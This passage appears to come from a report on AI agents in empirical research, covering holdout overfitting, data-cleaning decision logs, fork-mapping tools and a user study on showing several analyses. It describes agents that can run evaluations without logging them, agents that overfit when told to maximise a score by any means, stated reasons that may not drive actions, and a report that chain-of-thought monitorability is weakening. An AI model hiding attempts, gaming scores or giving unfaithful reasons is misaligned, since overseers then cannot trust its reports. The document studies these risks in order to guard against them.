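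Shin avoided this by scoring the holdout only after the agents had stopped. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a similar rule for agents that look for ways to make AI software cheaper to run. A candidate that fails the final test is rejected without further tuning. But anyone who now improves on Shin's second method will know how it did from 2017 to 2025, so they will need data from later quarters for a clean test.

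Limiting the feedback can make a holdout last longer. Dwork and colleagues proposed a program that only confirms when the training and holdout results are close, and otherwise returns a deliberately noisy figure. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told agents only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. On eight machine-learning tasks, this worked about as well as giving them full scores. For errors between 0 and 1, it also guarantees that the measured error is within

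√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

of the true error with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of independent test examples and N is the number of different sequences of answers the agent could have received. With 5,000 examples, the margin was about 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

Economic data are too scarce for this guarantee to help. For 65 independent quarters and a single method fixed in advance (N = 1, δ = 0.05), the margin is already about 17 points, and real quarters are not independent. Small samples also make overfitting more likely. Bertran, Roth and Wu found little overfitting in ordinary use with thousands of validation examples, but they did find it when they gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. The validation result was then more than 10 per cent better than the holdout result at 38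 of 102 checkpoints.

A language model's training data may also include outcomes from the holdout period. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, found that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation were comparable to standard benchmarks in simulated tests on past data, but largely inaccurate in real time. Shin's agents wrote rules instead of forecasting growth themselves, so they had less opportunity to use remembered outcomes. Still, a model trained on text about the pandemic might favor rules that adapt quickly after a shock. Only a test on quarters after the model's training can rule this out.

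### Forks inside the evaluator

The evaluator loaded a finished data file, so the agents could not choose how to prepare the data. This prevented them from improving their scores by dropping awkward quarters, but it also meant that none of the 661 attempts tested the choices made in preparing that file.

One choice is which version of the growth figures to use. Statistical agencies revise their estimates for years, and the original file contains figures as they stood in early 2018. A forecaster in 2005 would have had only early estimates of recent growth. The evaluator's date rule cannot detect the use of later revisions, because it checks which quarter a figure describes and not when the figure became available.

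Another choice is how to fill gaps when forecasters skip a survey. For the holdout, Shin interpolated linearly between the responses before and after each gap. Suppose a forecaster predicted growth of 1 per cent before the pandemic, skipped a survey, and then predicted −7 per cent. Interpolation gives −3 per cent for the missing survey, as if the forecaster had partly foreseen the collapse. Because the filled-in value uses a later forecast, it contains future information that the date rule is meant to exclude. Every method, including the simple average, received the same values, so the effect on the comparison could be small. Shin does not report how many values were missing.

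Shin also tried a second version of the data, rebuilt from the original sources with newer growth figures and separately filled gaps. The holdout results for the first two searches' methods hardly changed, at 0.946 and 0.808. The third method's result went from 1.089 to 0.962, so it now beat the simple average, even though growth figures for the search period had changed by only 0.08 percentage points on average. Neither result for the third method is statistically distinguishable from the simple average, but a reader who looked only at whether the figure was above or below 1 would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two versions. Scoring the final scripts on several defensible versions of the data would be an easy addition to the protocol.

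A locked evaluator also helps only if its score measures the right thing. Shin warns that an agent rewarded for a small p-value on the search data would be p-hacking automatically. Forecasting suits the method because forecasts can eventually be checked against the true outcome. In the wage survey, an evaluator could check how well a script predicts the wages of other workers, but better predictions would not guarantee a better estimate of the training course's effect. If the more ambitious workers chose the course, new data from the same survey would contain the same bias.

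### Attempts that the log can miss

In Shin's protocol, the agent writes its own log. It could run the evaluator without adding a row, or explore the data with other code before an attempt, and this would appear only in the trace. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally: tools for recording runs exist, but agents decide what to record and rarely check their reports against the record.

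The code behind the rows is also hard to recover. A version-control program saves each script during a search, so somebody with the original working folder can rerun an attempt. The public archive contains the logs and the final code but not this full history, so outsiders cannot rerun all 504 discarded attempts to check their scores.

Readers cannot tell from a complete log of one search how many other searches the user ran. Shin reports all three, but a user could run ten and publish only the best log. To prevent this, the user would have to commit in advance to the number of searches, the instructions and the evaluator, as with audited runs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends registration to prevent undisclosed specification search in studies that use agents as experimental subjects.

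### What a cleaning log would need

Shin's log has room for a score and a short description, which is enough to follow a search for better forecasts. A decision log for data cleaning needs more. This invented entry describes the outlier in the two groups of six numbers from the first section:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Remove values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles of each group |
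| Rows affected | One of six in group A (the value 30), none in group B |
| Alternatives tried | Three-standard-deviation rule, which removes nothing (p = 0.88); rank test on all values (p ≈ 0.12) |
| Results seen before the choice | Yes, p = 0.88 with all values |
| Result after the choice | p = 0.01 |
| Reason | The value 30 lies far from the rest of group A |

Each row of the log needs separate counts of removed records for each group, because a rule that removes 5 per cent of all records may remove 10 per cent from one group and none from the other. The log should also identify the records and keep their original values so that anyone can undo the step. The list of alternatives shows how much the result depends on the rule.

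The hardest field to fill in reliably is whether the agent had seen results. The agent's own statement is weak evidence. Even a chart of wages by group can reveal which exclusions would help. It would be better for a separate program to list every output the agent read before choosing the rule. A locked evaluator could also withhold the column that shows who took the training course until the agent has submitted its cleaned file. This would prevent the agent from choosing a rule for its effect on the comparison, though it could still choose a poor one.

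Some tools from 2026 cover parts of this. The closest is the cleaning agent in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026). It records the suspected problem, the evidence, the rule, the affected records and the action. It also preserves original values and lists the repairs it rejected. It has no field for whether the agent had seen the results of an analysis, because the tool cleans data without a research question. In tests with a small language model, the evidence the agent cited often shared little wording with the decision it was supposed to support, so a full log can still contain poor reasons.

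Records of alternatives are often sparse. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook used by humans* (2026) describes a notebook that people and agents shared for seven months. When somebody chose one of several curves fitted to the data, the notebook had no structured field for the reason, which survived only in the free text of one agent's study. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) proposes a fuller record for laboratory instruments, with the goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, the chosen action and the outcome. The same fields would also suit records of outlier rules.

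*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general format for agents' logs. It is a draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it has no formal standing. The format links each record to the previous one with a hash, a short code computed from a record's contents, so altering a record breaks the chain. But a record of a decision only has optional fields for the number of alternatives and a hash of the agent's reasoning. A reader could learn that the agent considered three outlier rules, and that nobody had changed the record since, without learning what the rules were.

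The draft does record whether each entry was written before or after the action. It also recommends that a program other than the agent write the entries, at least for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that already does something similar. The agent keeps a notebook of its methods and decisions, while the application records the agent's actions in a second log that the agent has no tool to edit. If that second log included the times of the cleaning step and the first regression, a reader could check which came first without relying on the agent's word.

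## Showing reviewers the choices an agent made

Even with a complete log, a reviewer may still have to work out which steps were choices and what the alternatives were. Suppose the log of the wage analysis runs to a hundred rounds of code. One line converts dates to a standard format, and another removes everyone with missing working hours. Both look routine, but only the second changes who is in the sample. The log also contains only what the agent did. If the agent never considered estimating the missing hours, that option won't appear in the log, and the reviewer has to think of it.

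Two projects from the autumn of 2026 address this problem. ForkSCOPE compares many analyses of the same question to find where they diverge. Agentic Path Maps show the user of a single analysis what other choices would have produced.

### Building the list of forks from the scripts

In September 2026, Balaji and colleagues described ForkSCOPE, which they designed to build its list of forks from the analyses instead of starting from a codebook.

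1. A language model divides each script into sections and labels every line as part of a decision or as something else, such as loading a file. It divides the report into claims and links each decision to the claims that describe it. A program rejects any division that leaves out part of the text.
2. The model groups decisions that different runs express in different words. Two decisions count as the same option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. In doubtful cases the model keeps them apart, because a wrong merger would create a false impression of agreement.
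3. The model groups options into forks by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. If so, they belong to different forks. If not, they are alternatives at the same fork.
4. A program checks the result against the scripts. If two supposed alternatives appear together in at least two runs, it separates them.

Two options belong to the same fork if an analyst cannot apply both in the same analysis. In the wage survey, deleting the people with missing hours and filling in their hours share a fork. Dropping outliers and taking logarithms belong to different forks because an analyst could do both. An analyst might also use one option from a fork in the main analysis and another as a robustness check, so ForkSCOPE makes an exception for declared checks. When the evidence cannot settle a question, ForkSCOPE refers it to a person.

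Readers can search the finished map for a word, open a fork, see which runs took each option, and trace an option back to the code. The viewer shows how much each fork contributes to the differences in results, but deliberately hides which option would raise or lower an estimate. Readers can also choose the option they find most defensible at each contested fork. ForkSCOPE then checks that these choices are compatible and finds similar runs.

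### A map of 223 red-card analyses

Balaji and colleagues tried ForkSCOPE on 207 of the red-card runs that Bertran and colleagues had produced with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on the analyses of 31 of the original human teams. They left out three agent runs because the reports were empty or too short. ForkSCOPE needs a script to extract decisions, and only 19 of the human teams had deposited one, so the map covers 223 analyses.

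These analyses contained 3,946 decisions, about 18 each, which ForkSCOPE grouped into 777 options at 317 forks. Only about 40 of the forks came up in more than ten analyses, and 18 came up in at least a quarter of all the analyses. ForkSCOPE's map included at least ten of the eleven decisions in Bertran and colleagues' codebook, but 60 per cent of the map's most common decisions had no counterpart in the codebook.

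ForkSCOPE recovered about 64 per cent of the agents' decisions and 53 per cent of the human teams' when it had only their reports and not their scripts. When a report mentioned a decision, the description matched the code 92 per cent of the time for agents and 85 per cent for human teams.

Between 7 and 9 per cent of decisions were "silent", meaning that they appeared in the code but no claim in the report referred to them. This is much lower than the share that ForkSCOPE failed to recover, probably because a vague sentence about cleaning the data can count as a reference without telling a reader what the analyst did. The figure is also uncertain, because in one comparison, using Sonnet instead of Opus to read the files roughly doubled it, and nobody has established which model was more accurate.

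To find the forks where analysts really differed, Balaji and colleagues calculated the effective number of options:

effective options = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is the share of analyses that took one option. Three options with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent count as 2.6 effective options, while shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent count as only 1.2. Seventeen forks had more than 1.5 effective options and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses. Balaji and colleagues call these forks pivotal.

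However, the formula counts "never reached this fork" as an option. If half of the analyses reach a fork and all make the same choice, the fork still has two effective options. Some of the 17 may therefore be steps that many analysts skipped, with little disagreement among those who took them.

The researchers also estimated how much each fork contributed to the agents' verdicts. The method of calculating standard errors contributed almost three times as much as the second-largest contributor, the choice of regression model. This fits Bertran and colleagues' finding that standard errors were the main difference between personas in these data. In runs not used to fit the model, the agents' choices at 36 forks predicted 29 per cent of the variation in verdicts but only 8 per cent of the variation in the log odds ratio.

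These contributions are only associations. An agent told to find support might choose lenient standard errors and also interpret its results generously, and the calculation would attribute both effects to the standard errors. The DECIDE scores avoid this problem, but they need a complete grid.

### Building the map again

ForkSCOPE depends on a language model's judgements, so Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the map from scratch to see how much it changed. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same. The rare forks were much less stable. When they repeated only the grouping of options into forks ten times, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317.

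Repeated groupings of the forks from the same input scored 0.62 on the adjusted Rand index, which runs from about 0 for chance agreement to 1 for identical groupings. This variation makes it hard to interpret Balaji and colleagues' comparison of the full map with one built from the agents alone, which scored 0.756 for the forks. They take that score as a promising sign that people and agents face much the same choices. But the forks differed more between repeated runs on the same input than between these two maps, and only 19 of the 223 analyses were human, too few to have changed the map much.

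Three of the researchers also judged samples of the map without seeing ForkSCOPE's answers. Two of them agreed with each other on 82 per cent of the judgements about options, and two builds of the map agreed on 85 per cent. In all 19 cases where both builds had merged a pair, most of the human judges would have merged it too. However, the judges found a recurring fault. Some forks combined the choice of which variables to include with the choice of how to transform them, so a reader would see options that are not real alternatives.

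The map cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis, roughly what Gao and Xiao paid for an agent to produce each one. It covers a single dataset. ForkSCOPE reads the finished script and report, so a regression that an agent tried and deleted will appear on the map only if the agent mentioned it in one of them.

### One result or several

Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested whether their map helps readers. *Agentic Path Maps* (November 2026) describes an experiment with a simpler display, in which 48 people saw either one analysis or several.

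The participants came mostly from one university and knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and whether a larger group of capuchin monkeys is more likely to win a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with results that ranged from negative to positive.

The choices in these analyses came from *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for data-analysis agents. For the benchmark, 11 trained analysts worked independently on 12 datasets and reviewed each other's choices. This produced 536 decisions, including which variables to use, how to transform the data and which model to fit. The analysts also reviewed suggestions from GPT-4. They agreed on 75 per cent of the data transformations that people had proposed, but on only 27 per cent of GPT-4's.

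An agent called DataVoyager carried out the chosen analyses. The researchers told participants that AI had generated the results, and revealed only at the end that people had designed the analyses. Each task had three steps:

1. The participant marked the most likely answer on a scale and set a range of plausible alternatives.
2. The participant studied a single analysis in one task and several in the other. The single analysis always had the lowest or highest of the nine results. Half of the participants saw three results in the other task (the lowest, middle and highest), and half saw all nine. They could open each choice to read a description and a rationale.
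3. With the results hidden, the participant marked the scale again and answered questions about mental effort.

The researchers measured overreliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose someone first thinks an effect is 2, sees a single result of 10 and then settles on 8. The weight is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. When participants saw several results, the researchers used the one the person had moved towards. If the same person saw results from −6 to 10 and settled on 4, the weight on the result of 10 would be 2/8, or 0.25.

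### Less reliance and more effort

The table shows the differences in standard deviations, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

| Measure | Several analyses compared with one | Nine analyses compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) | −0.20 (−0.74 to 0.34) |
| Distance of final belief from the middle result | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) | −0.24 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
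| Width of the range of plausible answers | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) | 0.03 (−0.40 to 0.44) |
| Time spent on the results | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) | 0.18 (−0.42 to 0.74) |
| Effort caused by the task's complexity | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.22 (−0.36 to 0.78) |
| Effort caused by the presentation | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) | 0.08 (−0.47 to 0.68) |
| Effort that contributes to learning | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) | −0.14 (−0.75 to 0.43) |

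Seeing several analyses lowered the weight of advice by 0.28. In the example, the person's final belief would move about 2.2 points less towards the result of 10. Participants also spent over two minutes longer on the results and rated the task's complexity 0.67 points higher on a nine-point scale. The effect on the weight of advice is medium-sized by the usual standard for differences between averages. The researchers call it very large, but they used thresholds that psychologists developed for correlations.

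The lower weight does not prove that people understood the analyses better. Someone who took a rough average of the numbers on the screen would also move away from the extremes, and five participants described relying on the middle result, which is not necessarily the right one. Participants also remained almost as certain as before, although they had just seen defensible analyses give opposite answers.

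The weight of advice can become very large or negative if the displayed result is close to the initial belief. The researchers found such outliers and removed values below −0.5 or above 1.5, although their preregistered plan did not include this exclusion. They disclosed the change, but the rule that Simmons and colleagues proposed would also require them to report the result with those values included.

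The comparison between three and nine analyses is inconclusive. It was not preregistered, each group had only 24 people, and every range in that column includes zero. The researchers suggest that a sample may offer a good balance between understanding and effort. But their sample of three included both extremes, so it showed the full spread. An agent that showed three similar alternatives could make a fragile result look robust.

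Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific control variable or model, and ten more spoke only generally of changing the variables or the model. Experienced analysts might do better, but users like these are unlikely to notice a missing option from a published trace.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from seeing only one result, because it always showed the most extreme one, and an agent's usual choice might be closer to the middle. Human experts had accepted the alternatives in the experiment, but agents may suggest worse ones, as GPT-4 did for *BLADE*. Some participants found the tasks confusing and gave implausible answers.

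### Valid for the task, wrong for the user

*Agentic Path Maps* distinguishes between a result that is valid for the task and one that is valid for the user. In its example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a correct price on the website, but it is for state residents, and some of the children live elsewhere. The price satisfies everything in the request but is wrong for this group.

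A statistical analysis can fail in the same way. Suppose the user who asked about the training course plans to offer it to part-time workers, and the agent keeps only full-time employees in the data. A reviewer could check every line and correctly find the analysis sound, because the user's plan appears in neither the request nor the trace. Only the user can spot the mismatch, and they first have to learn that the agent selected employees by working hours.

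A path map lets the agent finish the analysis and then shows the user the choices that matter. The agent could instead ask about such choices before it starts, but an analysis may involve dozens of them, and few users would want to answer that many questions.

The same display could help a user to p-hack. Two participants raised this concern, and one described choosing the analysis that best matched their own beliefs. Hiding the direction of each option's effect, as ForkSCOPE does, would reduce the temptation. An agent could first list the influential choices without their results, ask the user to pick the ones that fit their purpose, and then reveal the whole distribution.

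### Stated reasons

Both tools also show reasons for the choices, but these reasons are weaker evidence than the code. Anyone can rerun a script that deletes the value 30 from group A and confirm that the value disappears. If the agent says it deleted the value as a probable typing error, rerunning the script will not show whether that was the reason.

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that the plans agents write and the reasons they give for using a tool may not determine what they do, and may only justify it afterwards. In an example from *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent answered a question about global warming. Researchers then forced its reasoning to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, but its final answer barely changed. Ignoring the false premise presumably made the answer better, but the written reasoning had not produced it.

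Written reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models, so the ability will probably keep growing.

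*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing whether written reasoning matters by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. A reviewer can test an agent's reason for a cleaning rule in a similar way, by moving the outlier to group B and running the agent again. If the agent really deleted the outlier because it was far from the other values, the agent should still delete it.
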